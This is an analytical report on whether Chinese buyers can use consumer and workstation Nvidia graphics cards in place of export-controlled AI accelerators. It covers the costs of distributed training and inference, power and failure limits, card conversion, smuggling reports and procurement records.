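For a buyer in China, the comparison can go the other way, because controls raise the price of accelerators more than that of gaming cards. A B300 rack reportedly sells for $2.8 million on the black market, or $350,000 per chip if it holds eight. Nine gaming cards at $3,500 each cost less than a tenth as much as one of those chips. The two prices are about a year apart, so the ratio is a rough guide, but it shows why a buyer without access to accelerators might accept a clumsy, power-hungry substitute.

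IAPS was fairly optimistic about substituting gaming cards for data-centre GPUs, which it estimated would be about three times faster at training large models in 2025. A card with a third of the speed at a tenth of the price is still good value. The estimate assumes that the buyer has overcome practical problems such as driver software and cards that are the wrong shape for servers. IAPS considered these problems manageable with substantial engineering effort, but a comparison of card prices leaves out the cost of that work.

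### Whether the gap has widened

IAPS expected the gap in training speed between data-centre accelerators and gaming cards to grow from about three times in 2025 to five times in 2035. The gap between the best products of each class has widened. In 2022 Nvidia's leading accelerator, the H100, had about three times the dense 8-bit speed of the RTX 4090 and a little over three times its memory and bandwidth. The B300 of 2025 has six times the 8-bit speed of the RTX 5090, nine times the memory and 4.5 times the bandwidth.

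Longer trends also show data-centre GPUs improving faster than gaming cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs doubled about every 1.4 years between the mid-2000s and 2025. The 16-bit speed of gaming cards rose from 142 trillion operations per second for the RTX 3090 in 2020 to 419 trillion for the RTX 5090 in early 2025, doubling every 2.8 years. The periods differ, and the longer one includes the one-time gain from the introduction of tensor cores.

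The gap has widened partly because Nvidia's B300 combines two large pieces of silicon in a single package sold as one chip. It draws far more power than an H100 and costs about twice as much. Gaming cards' advantage in rated speed per dollar has hardly changed. The RTX 4090, which cost $1,599 at launch, gave between five and eight times as much 8-bit speed per dollar as an H100, and the RTX 5090 gives about six times as much as a B300. But a buyer now needs twice as many gaming cards to match one accelerator.

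The gap is wider still for cards that a Chinese buyer can import without a licence. The RTX 5090D V2 has a twelfth of the B300's memory, a sixth of its bandwidth and less than a twelfth of its 4-bit speed. IAPS warned that the trend could reverse if consumer cards became Nvidia's only way into the Chinese AI market. The RTX Pro 5500 partly reverses it by pairing a gaming chip with much more memory, but Nvidia sells it as a workstation card at nearly six times the 5090's launch price.

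## What is lost when many consumer devices are linked

Ten thousand gaming cards do ten thousand times as much arithmetic as one only if none of them has to wait for the others. Some jobs almost fully meet this condition, but training a large AI model does not, because the cards must keep exchanging results. Over ordinary network cables, they can spend more than 95 per cent of their time waiting. Since 2023 developers have found ways to cut this waiting sharply, but they have demonstrated them mostly on data-centre accelerators.

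### Jobs that hardly need a network

Each PlayStation 3 in Folding@home worked for hours on its own piece of a protein simulation, sent back a small result and exchanged no data with the other consoles. Millions of consoles could therefore contribute over slow home connections.

Cryptocurrency mining needs even less communication. A miner's card combines a list of transactions with a guessed number, runs them through a fixed formula and checks whether the result falls below a target. No guess depends on any other, so ten thousand cards make ten thousand times as many guesses as one. Miners filled halls with gaming cards until Ethereum, a major cryptocurrency, stopped using mining in September 2022. They often attached each card through the narrowest kind of expansion slot because little data had to pass through it.

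Gensyn, a company that promotes decentralised AI training, draws inspiration from Folding@home and similar volunteer projects. Those projects show that people will lend their machines, but they provide little evidence of how fast those machines could train a model.

At each step of training, the computers run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, and calculate a gradient, a list with one suggested correction for every parameter. They then adjust the parameters and start on the next batch, which needs the adjusted model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the chips in a conventional training run update each other several times a second.

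### Three ways to split the work

In data parallelism, each device or group of devices holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. Once per step, they exchange their gradients and average them, which keeps the copies identical. The amount of data they exchange depends on the size of the model, not on how much text they process.

Pipeline parallelism gives each device a few of the model's layers, the successive steps of calculation between input and output. Each device runs text through its own layers and passes the intermediate results to the next. Corrections later travel back the same way. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters and 80 layers that represents each token as 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the results for 2,048 tokens take up about 34 megabytes, which takes 0.03 seconds to send at 10 gigabits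 per second. The weakness of a pipeline is that the slowest device limits the speed of all the others.

Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer among devices. The devices have to combine their partial results before any of them can continue, normally twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. If eight cards share one layer of the same model, each has to send about 235 megabytes for every 2,048 tokens. Eight RTX 5090s need at least 6 milliseconds for the arithmetic in that layer. The exchange adds half a millisecond at the speed of an H100's NVLink and nearly 4 milliseconds through the cards' expansion slots. Over a 10-gigabit network it adds about 190 milliseconds, so the cards would be computing for about 3 per cent of the time.

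Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a single server where they can. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports that tensor parallelism's data exchanges take up most of the training time once they cross between servers, but that pipeline parallelism can run across servers without holding up the whole calculation.

Large training runs combine all three methods. Nvidia began training its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 1,536 H100s and later raised the number to 6,144, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). In the first stage, eight chips shared each layer over NVLink, twelve such groups formed a pipeline, and sixteen pipelines each processed different text. The chips reached 42.4 per cent of their peak speed in that stage. An owner of gaming cards could copy this layout, but the eight cards in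 each server would have to communicate through expansion slots, and Nvidia's driver would send their data through the server's main memory.

### What one exchange costs

Suppose a developer uses data parallelism to train a model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients take up 140 gigabytes. Participants usually average them with a ring exchange. Each passes pieces to its neighbour until every piece contains everyone's contribution, and then the finished pieces go round the ring again. With n participants, each sends 2 × (n − 1)/n × 140 gigabytes, which is close to 280 gigabytes when n is large.

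Sending 280 gigabytes takes 5.6 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second, a speed found in AI data centres. It takes 224 seconds at 10 gigabits per second and more than 37 minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

Training a 70-billion-parameter model fills the memory of about 35 RTX 5090 gaming cards, so each participant must be a group of cards. Ten thousand cards would make about 285 groups, each holding one copy of the model. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would process a batch of 8 million tokens in about 4 seconds. If each group had one 10-gigabit link, the cards would then wait 224 seconds for the groups to exchange gradients, and would spend less than 2 per cent of their time computing.

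The cards would spend much more of their time computing if each had its own 10-gigabit link. Each card would then exchange gradients only for its own thirty-fifth of the model, which takes 6.4 seconds, and the cards would compute for about 38 per cent of the time. Software could raise this share by sending some gradients while the cards are still calculating others. But the estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the 35 cards in a group lose no time exchanging data among themselves.

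### Exchanging less often

The most important change in method came from Google DeepMind's *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which lets each group of devices train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes to their copies since the common starting point and continue training from the result.

If the groups exchange data every 500 steps, the 224 seconds in the example average 0.45 seconds per step. The groups would compute for about 33 minutes, then pause for less than 4 minutes to exchange data. Even with a single 10-gigabit link per group, the cards would be computing 90 per cent of the time.

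Copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can harm learning. Douillard and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They trained a model with 150 million parameters in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then trained eight copies of it for another 64,000. This method reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing. A single copy trained for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

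*OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an independent replication, got slightly less favourable results. Its eight copies needed all 88,000 steps to match ordinary data parallelism, whereas DeepMind's had matched it by around step 64,000.

The increase in error seems to be smaller for larger models than for these tiny ones. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) had the copies exchange every 30 steps. Using eight copies raised the loss, another measure of prediction error, by 3.9 per cent for a model with 35 million parameters but by only 1.1 per cent for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, two copies gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, and four gave a loss 0.3 per cent higher.

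Charles and colleagues also simulated the link speed needed to keep chips computing half the time. For a model with 405 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism needed 126.5 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo needed 2 gigabits per second with an exchange every 100 steps and 0.7 with one every 300. A cluster using DiLoCo could therefore have links far slower than the 100-gigabit threshold in President Biden's revoked order.

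Reducing communication does not solve the problem of having thousands of weak devices. Douillard and colleagues found that going from 8 copies of a model to 64 used eight times as much computing but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results implies that 285 copies would raise the loss by about 7 per cent over a single copy, to roughly that of an ordinary model half the size. They never tested more than eight copies, so the formula may be badly wrong at 285, but it suggests that an owner should not run hundreds of groups almost independently. It would make more sense for cards in the same hall to exchange data at every step over good local links, and to use DiLoCo only between a few halls.

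### What developers have trained over the internet

Three companies are known for training models over the internet. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts AI models, distinguishes them by method: Prime Intellect uses data parallelism, Pluralis Research splits the model itself, and Nous Research compresses the data the machines exchange. Developers can combine methods. For example, Covenant AI, which trained Covenant-72B, compresses its exchanges and also makes them infrequent.

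Lidin and colleagues report on the data-parallel runs, including their own. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, who work for Pluralis, report the figures for the company's run in *Agora* (2026). The table compares these runs with Nvidia's conventional one.

| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Connection | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 (Nvidia) | 1,536 H100s in the first stage, later 6,144 | 340 billion | Data-centre network, NVLink inside servers | 42% of peak speed in the first stage |
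| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 10 billion | Internet | 82% of time spent computing |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | Not given by Lidin and colleagues | 40 billion | Internet | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | Up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s | 72 billion | Internet, 500 megabits per second down and 110 up | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | About 105 gaming, workstation and data-centre cards | 8.6 billion | Internet, at least 200 megabits per second | 24% of peak speed |

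The percentage of time a chip spends computing is not comparable with the percentage of its peak speed it reaches, because a chip can compute nearly all the time and still run well below its peak. In Covenant-72B, each group processed about 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, then needed 70 seconds for the exchange. The processing rate during those 20 minutes works out at around 530 trillion operations per second for each B200, roughly a quarter of its peak.

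Covenant-72B is the largest training run of this kind, according to its developers. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly more than Meta's similarly sized Llama 2. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result shows that the method works at this scale but doesn't show that it can produce a leading model. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

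It is weak evidence for gaming cards. The B200 is a data-centre accelerator of the generation before the B300, and eight of them have enough memory for a whole copy of the model. Each group of eight could exchange data constantly over NVLink and send only compressed updates over the internet, at less than a hundredth of the usual volume. Replacing one group would take at least 35 RTX 5090s in several computers, and the constant exchanges would have to run over much slower links. INTELLECT-1 also relied on groups of eight H100s.

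Success in joining large data centres would also show little about linking home computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates training by big operators across several of their own sites from training by volunteers over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates the operators' version with a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, each of which is itself an enormous data centre.

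### The best test of gaming cards

Pluralis-8B comes closest to testing consumer hardware at scale. Pluralis trained the model on 500 billion tokens from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Outside contributors connected 330 machines over the course of the run, and RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55 per cent of them.

Pluralis divided the model into seven stages, with several cards working on each, so no card held the whole model. Coordinating programs sent each piece of text along a route of available cards. As in SWARM parallelism, an earlier method, this routing means a broken machine does not stop the pipeline. Pluralis also cut the data passing between stages about 100-fold. Cards on the same stage trained separately and, every 20 steps, averaged 5 per cent of their parameters in the background.

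The system produced 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of peak computing power as a conventional H100 cluster training a model of similar size, a strong result for machines linked over the internet. Together the cards had the peak speed of about 40 H100s, so they did the work of about 25 H100s in a conventional cluster.

Pluralis used better hardware than "consumer GPUs on internet connections" suggests. It limited outside machines to about 60 at a time and ran 44 of its own in a data centre. It ran the first and last stages, which had six layers each instead of four, entirely on its own machines. The machines in those two stages supplied 30 per cent of total peak speed. Judging by their speed, they used RTX Pro 6000 workstation cards. If its other machines used the same cards, Pluralis supplied more than half of the computing power itself.

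The outside machines also included many L40S data-centre cards and workstation cards. Gaming cards made up about half of the outside machines in late May and about 40 per cent by late June, so they accounted for only 24 to 30 of the roughly 105 cards running at any one time. A cluster of gaming cards alone might have done worse.

The contributors with the longest network delays processed about 40 per cent less than those with the shortest, while bandwidth above the 200-megabit minimum made no difference. Some of that gap comes from the cards rather than the delays, since the machines with long delays were mostly gaming PCs. An owner with every card in one building would have far shorter delays and could probably beat Pluralis's efficiency on a model of this size.

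The finished model learned almost as well as one that Pluralis trained for comparison on a reliable cluster. Both used the same compression, so the comparison does not measure any harm from compression. In a separate test of a model with about a billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found no such harm over 10,000 steps. It is not known whether the method would work with 70 billion parameters. Pluralis-8B used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B.

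In smaller experiments, *LLMQ* (2025) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on a single computer with four RTX 4090s. Its software replaces some of Nvidia's standard routines for moving data between cards. Using 8-bit arithmetic sped up training of the larger models by about 50 per cent. A much weaker gaming card, the RTX 5060 Ti, usually achieved slightly better utilisation than the 4090, probably because a slower chip waits less for data.

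*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) used a server with eight RTX 4090s and 800 gigabytes of main memory. It fully trained smaller models and adapted one with 235 billion parameters using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA needs far less memory than full training, so a small group of gaming cards can customise a large model that it could not have created.

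Volunteers got useful results even before these methods existed. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a training run that took 22 days on consumer hardware and would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPU from 2017. The model had to be small because every participant held a full copy of it.

Pluralis's 63 per cent figure gives some support to IAPS's optimism about training on gaming cards, at least for a model with 8.6 billion parameters. No published run on gaming cards supports that optimism for models ten or a hundred times larger, which need more cards per copy and more communication between them.

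### Running finished models

Running a model on linked cards is easier than training one, because the cards don't have to exchange gradients. If the model fits on one card or a small group, ten thousand cards can hold many copies, each answering different users' questions. Like the computers of Folding@home volunteers, the copies don't need to communicate with each other.

Within a group, gaming cards are better suited to reading a question than to writing the answer, because memory bandwidth limits the writing. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, can run on three RTX 5090s that take turns. Each token of the answer then needs 39 milliseconds of memory reads but less than 0.2 milliseconds of arithmetic at peak speed, so the cards' main strength, arithmetic, goes almost unused. Reading a question of 10,000 tokens needs about 4 seconds of arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation,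 and memory bandwidth hardly limits the cards.

The network also affects writing an answer differently from reading a question. For each token it writes, the group sends only about 16 kilobytes from one card to the next, which even home equipment carries in a fraction of a millisecond. But the next token cannot start until the last one has passed through every card, so the delays add up. Suppose the three cards are in different homes and each hop takes 14 milliseconds, half the median round-trip delay of Pluralis's contributors. Three hops add 42 milliseconds per token, and the speed for one user falls from about 26 tokens per second to 12. By contrast, a question of 10,000 tokens can cross each link all at once or in a few large pieces.

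*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes how to get round these delays by changing the model so that each trip through the chain of computers produces a whole sequence of text instead of one token. The paper reports that this is faster than ordinary generation over the internet, but a buyer could not simply apply the method to an existing open model.

Large open models need more memory than three cards provide. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each and need at least 21 RTX 5090s to hold them. The model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so the cards, working one at a time, could generate at most 48 tokens per second for one user.

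Apple's desktop computers are an alternative because their processor and graphics circuits share one large memory. The Mac Studio with Apple's M3 Ultra chip came with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at about 819 gigabytes per second. Two of them can hold DeepSeek-V3. Their memory bandwidth would limit them to 22 tokens per second for one user, which is fast enough for a conversation, though real systems are slower than this limit. They are also much slower at arithmetic than RTX 5090s, so a user who asked a long question would have to wait for the answer.

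### Breakdowns, power and heat

In ordinary training, one broken device stops all the others. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Most of the interruptions came from faults in the GPUs or their memory. Meta's engineers could swap in spare machines and restart from a recent saved copy of the model.

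At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 gaming cards would be interrupted about every five hours. Matching Meta's cluster in training arithmetic would take about 77,000 RTX 5090s, and one would fail every 40 minutes. If each restart took 10 minutes, the cluster would lose a quarter of its time, not counting the time spent repeating work done since the last saved copy. The actual failure rate could be higher, since manufacturers do not design gaming cards to run day and night in crowded servers.

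Pluralis's system avoids most of these stoppages. Outside machines left 607 times in about five weeks, roughly once every 80 minutes, and the rest kept working. When many left at once around step 40,000, the model's predictions got worse but recovered within a few thousand steps. The drawback is that some cards miss an exchange and continue with slightly outdated parameters. In tests with a smaller model, learning got worse when fewer than about 85 per cent of the cards took part in the averaging.

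Better software cannot remove the cost of electricity. Ten thousand RTX 5090s draw up to 5.75 megawatts, not counting the computers they run in. About 2,130 H100s have the same capacity for training arithmetic and draw 1.5 megawatts, roughly a quarter as much. If the gaming cards also achieved 63 per cent of the H100s' efficiency, as the cards in Pluralis-8B did, they would use about six times as much power for the same work.

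Nearly all of this power turns into heat. Data-centre accelerators sit in servers designed to carry it away, with strong fans or liquid cooling. A gaming card has its own fans, which suit a roomy PC case. When cards are packed side by side, they draw in each other's hot air and slow down to prevent overheating.

Spreading the cards over many buildings would make them easier to cool and their power use less conspicuous. A typical European household circuit supplies about 3.7 kilowatts, enough for six RTX 5090s, not counting the computers they run in, so ten thousand cards would need about 1,700 such circuits. But the cards would then have to communicate over the internet, which has longer delays, and in Pluralis's run longer delays coincided with slower work. An owner who wants to train a large model efficiently therefore has good reason to put all the cards in one hall, where an electricity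 company can see the load.

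## Bulk buying and conversion of graphics cards in China

Chinese companies have bought graphics cards for AI on a far larger scale than any console project. They began with gaming cards, and by late 2026 they were ordering workstation cards by the million. Most of the figures come from anonymous sources in news reports. The largest are for orders of the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia had barely begun to ship by December 2026.

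### Turning gaming cards into server cards

After the United States put the RTX 4090 over its chip limit in October 2023, traders in neighbouring countries offered the card to buyers in China. TweakTown's *Vietnamese traders/scalpers tease 100s of GeForce RTX 4090 cards* has photographs of a reseller with more than 100 of the cards for sale to China, where the price had passed $4,000, two and a half times the launch price. The photographs don't show who bought the cards.

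In early 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese factories were taking RTX 4090s apart and moving the chips onto new circuit boards. One manager counted more than 4,000 cards in a month. At that rate, a factory would convert about 48,000 cards a year, but the count comes from one unnamed person and covers only one month, and no reliable total exists for the trade. Later reports describe the same conversion of the RTX 5090.

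An ordinary RTX 4090 is thick and blows hot air into the PC case. A converted card is slimmer and pushes the air out at the back, so several fit side by side in a server. Many conversions also double the memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes, so it fits on one 48-gigabyte card instead of being split across two ordinary cards and slowed by the link between them.

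Conversion doesn't change the chip, so the card computes no faster, still lacks NVLink, and still reads its memory at roughly 1,000 gigabytes per second. At that speed, it can read its full 48 gigabytes about 21 times a second, so a model that fills the memory can generate at most about 21 tokens per second for one user.

Nvidia responded that taking gaming cards apart is not a viable way to build data-centre clusters for AI. The company had a commercial reason to say so, since it would rather sell accelerators. It was probably right about training large models, because the links between the cards remain poor. But running trained models requires much less communication between cards, and some Chinese data centres did use converted cards.

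The evidence for bulk buying and conversion comes from the second-hand market. TechRadar, citing the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes, reported that AI data centres in China were removing RTX 4090Ds with 48 gigabytes of memory from their racks and selling them for nearly $6,000 each. Nvidia sold the 4090D with 24 gigabytes, so these cards must have been converted. The operators reportedly made money faster by selling the cards than by renting them out. Some observers blamed overcapacity, while others thought the data centres were making room for newer chips. *China's AI data centers resort to reselling graphics cards* (Liang and Chen) dates the resales to the weeks after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025.

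### Whether the RTX 5090 may be shipped to China

Press reports contradict each other on the legal status of the RTX 5090. Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*, relaying September 2025 Reuters reporting, describes the card as banned by the United States for use in China but easy to find on the grey market (through unofficial sellers). It sold there for less than half the price of the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia had designed for China and priced at about 50,000 yuan ($7,000). According to Tom's Hardware, the October 2026 *Financial Times* report on China's purchases counts the RTX 5090 among chips that comply with US export controls.

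Reuters is right that US export controls cover the RTX 5090. The card scores above the US chip limit, so a shipment to China needs a licence or the exception for gaming cards, and no report mentions an approval. This is consistent with an Nvidia spokesperson's complaint to Reuters that the controls still cover gaming products released almost five years ago, since the RTX 5090 is faster than any of those.

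Nvidia designed the slower RTX 5090D and 5090D V2 to comply with the rules. The October report may have used "RTX 5090" for the whole family, or may have included cards from the grey market. In either case, a full RTX 5090 in a Chinese data centre most likely got there without American permission. A company that buys thousands of them is relying on smuggling, not on a gap in the rules.

It is hard to say how many cards have reached China. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s “Banned” RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China*, relies on a Reddit post with a picture of wrapped pallets, which is very weak evidence. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly cuts B40 AI GPU production* (2025) reports an analyst's note, posted on X, that Chinese companies were "largely dependent" on RTX 5090s and older accelerators for running AI models. The note gives no number of cards. The note and the Reuters report together make a steady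 grey-market supply plausible, but none of these sources can show whether it amounted to tens of thousands of cards or hundreds of thousands.

### China's own ban on a gaming card

Chinese customs reportedly added the RTX 5090D V2 to its list of banned goods on 15 May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* relays a *Financial Times* report that cited a document and two people familiar with the matter. This evidence is better than most in this field, but it doesn't show how strictly customs officers apply the ban.

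Nvidia had sold the card to Chinese gamers and 3D artists, and AI developers without access to better chips had also bought it. Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia în plină vizită* adds that Beijing was also blocking the H20 and H200, two accelerators that Washington had agreed to let Chinese companies buy. President Trump, who had just visited Beijing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that China had chosen not to approve the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips.

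The ban left no lawful way to bring Nvidia's fastest gaming cards into China. US rules block the RTX 5090, the reported US limit on memory speed blocks the 5090D, and Chinese customs blocks the 5090D V2. The next card down, the RTX 5080, has 16 gigabytes of memory and does not appear in reports of the ban. The ban does not affect cards already in the country, and smugglers who were already breaking US rules may ignore it too.

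### A million cards in 2026

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation chips that year. *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, a fuller account from Taiwan's UDN, attributes the demand to a shortage of AI chips. Chinese suppliers expected to deliver about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, including a million made abroad, while Chinese companies wanted well over 5 million. The Nvidia cards filled part of the gap of roughly 1.5 million.

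This comparison is based on the number of chips, not on how powerful they are. The Nvidia cards are weaker in most respects than Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese accelerator. Companies use them for simpler work, such as processing users' questions before another chip generates the answers. Many Chinese programmers also know CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and find Huawei's equivalent harder to use.

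The million includes both consumer and workstation cards, but most are probably workstation cards. Companies could buy the two main workstation models, the RTX Pro 6000D and the RTX Pro 5000, without going through smugglers. TweakTown's analyst put 2025 production of the B40, apparently another name for the 6000D, at 900,000, all intended for China. Those cards alone could nearly account for the million, although some of them must have sold in 2025.

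Some of the million may also have still been on order when the report appeared, since UDN's headline refers to orders while its text refers to purchases.

### Orders for the RTX Pro 5500

The biggest figures concern the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia announced in September 2026. Four news organisations have published estimates, all from anonymous sources. UDN relays the *Financial Times* figure, and The Indian Express carries the Reuters report. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* and a Russian article, *Nvidia поставит китайским компаниям лишь 1% заказанных видеокарт RTX Pro 5500* (2026), summarise Bloomberg's report. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* gives the newest estimate, from the American technology outlet The Information.

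| Original report | Orders from China | What Nvidia can supply |
|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times*, October 2026 | Over 2 million | Shipments from the end of 2026 at the earliest |
| Reuters, October 2026 | Over 3 million from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent; over 6 million in all | 5 to 10 per cent of the quantities requested; at most 3 million worldwide in 2027 |
| Bloomberg, November 2026 | Almost $70 billion, or about 6.4 million at $11,000 each | About 1 per cent in the following months; about 700,000 by the end of 2027 if production grows |
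| The Information, December 2026 | Over 10 million | 6 million planned over one to two years |

The supply estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and customers. One per cent of 6.4 million is 64,000, which matches Bloomberg's "some tens of thousands" and covers only the first few months. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) puts that period at four months. Five to ten per cent of 6 million is 300,000 to 600,000, close to Bloomberg's 700,000 by the end of 2027. The ceiling of 3 million a year is for Nvidia's worldwide production, and two years at that rate would give The Information's 6 million.

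These estimates conflict, because if Nvidia makes 3 million cards in 2027 and Chinese companies want more than twice that many, they should get more than 700,000. Nvidia may be reserving cards for other countries, its factories may produce less than the maximum, or it may have raised its plans between the November and December reports. The safest estimate is that China will receive tens of thousands of cards by early 2027 and several hundred thousand by the end of that year. It would receive millions only if the highest production estimate is right and both governments allow the sales.

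Despite this demand, there had been no large deliveries by early December 2026. Reuters's sources expected samples that month and commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027. Bloomberg's sources expected Chinese developers to get a few thousand cards before the end of the year. Chinese firms had ordered $35 billion worth of the cards, not "spent" that amount as Tom's Hardware wrote, and Nvidia had told them it could not guarantee to fill the orders.

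The orders may also overstate what companies would pay for. A buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and a company that asks several distributors for the same cards could be counted more than once. At $11,000 each, 10 million cards would cost $110 billion. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in China in 2026, according to Antena 3. It seems unlikely that the same customers were ready to spend five times as much on one workstation card.

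There is firmer evidence for one much smaller purchase. Tansun Technology, a listed company in Shenzhen that provides financial software and computing services, disclosed on 13 October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 of the cards. It did not name the seller, and it warned investors that shortages and export rules could delay or reduce the delivery. At the reported price of $11,400 each, the cards would cost $228 million.

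The orders are mainly for inference, but The Information reported that in early tests, ByteDance and others had also been able to pretrain small AI models by linking many of the cards together. Pretraining is the first and most demanding stage of training. The report is hard to reconcile with the fact that the cards had not yet gone on general sale. The companies may have had samples, in which case "many" is unlikely to mean thousands. None of the accounts includes the size of the models.

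許 describes the plan in *黃仁勳風波未平息 中國企業改買英偉達「RTX Pro 5500」逾千萬顆* as a cluster of linked desktop computers, but other details of The Information's report suggest ordinary servers filled with workstation cards. Chinese companies have asked server manufacturers to get more performance out of the card, and Nvidia was developing a rack to hold 256 of them. The companies are planning a conventional data centre with weaker chips rather than a warehouse of household PCs.

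### What procurement records show

Chinese public institutions publish notices of what they want to buy and which supplier won the contract. These notices are more reliable than anonymous estimates, and they list very few consumer graphics cards.

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade and gets most of its money from the US government, searched such contracts for the period July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). The average of about $30,000 per chip is many times the price of a gaming card, so most of the 56 must have been accelerators. The buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products and used regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia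 goods.

Gaming cards do appear in one of its examples. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for ten RTX 4090s and two A800 accelerators to control equipment at a container terminal remotely. The university has also supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer. The link this shows between consumer cards and a buyer with military connections is weak, because the stated purpose was civilian, the order was tiny, and nobody had yet won the contract.

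C4ADS (2026) found in its full September report that most of the institutions behind the 56 chips had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. It also traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that these included AD102-series chips as well as A100s and H100s. AD102 is the chip in the RTX 4090, but Nvidia also uses it in workstation and data-centre cards, so the label does not prove that anyone was rerouting gaming cards.

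The "billions" in that headline refer to imports by Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that the United States blacklisted in November. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into South-East Asia, and examines who owns the company. This is far from proof that all of the hardware reached China.

Costello (2026), writing for the business-intelligence firm WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found a network of 374 companies involved in supplying advanced chips. Thubron reports in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that military units sought Nvidia products about 500 times between 2019 and 2025, for work that included simulating nuclear explosions. The records list the A100, A800, H100 and H800, which are all data-centre accelerators. Many describe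 a single server with eight chips. A procurement notice also does not prove that the unit received what it requested.

One military cybersecurity unit wanted A100 servers to run Hashcat, a program that guesses passwords. Gaming cards do this job very well, for the same reason they suited cryptocurrency mining. The unit still asked for A100s, which suggests that military buyers were not so short of accelerators that they had to settle for gaming cards.

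The trade continued into late 2026. Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*, based on a Reuters investigation, reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is blacklisted and researches missiles and military aircraft, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October for 874,700 yuan in total, or about $61,500 each. For a laboratory that needs only a few accelerators, paying that price is easier than building and programming a cluster of gaming cards.

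These records are incomplete, however. The investigators searched for restricted chips, so they would not have counted an RTX 4090D or a gaming PC bought in a shop, and commercial companies such as ByteDance don't publish their contracts. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 56 chips are therefore a small sample of how institutions buy and can't be used to estimate the size of the market.

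### What holds bulk buyers back

Production is the tightest limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and from 2027 Nvidia is expected to use much of its capacity there for Rubin, its next generation of data-centre accelerators. Reuters's sources gave this as one reason Nvidia could not promise full deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500.

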